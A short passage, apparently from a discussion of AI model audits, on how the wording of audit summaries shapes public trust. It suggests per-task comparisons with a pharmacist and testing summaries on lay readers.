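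The risk also depends on the wording. A seal that says "audited" invites people to assume that someone has checked everything. Showing the model's result on one task next to a pharmacist's gives them a reason to keep checking. Before publishing a summary, auditors could test it on lay people to see whether they trust the model for the tasks it passed and remain cautious about the rest.
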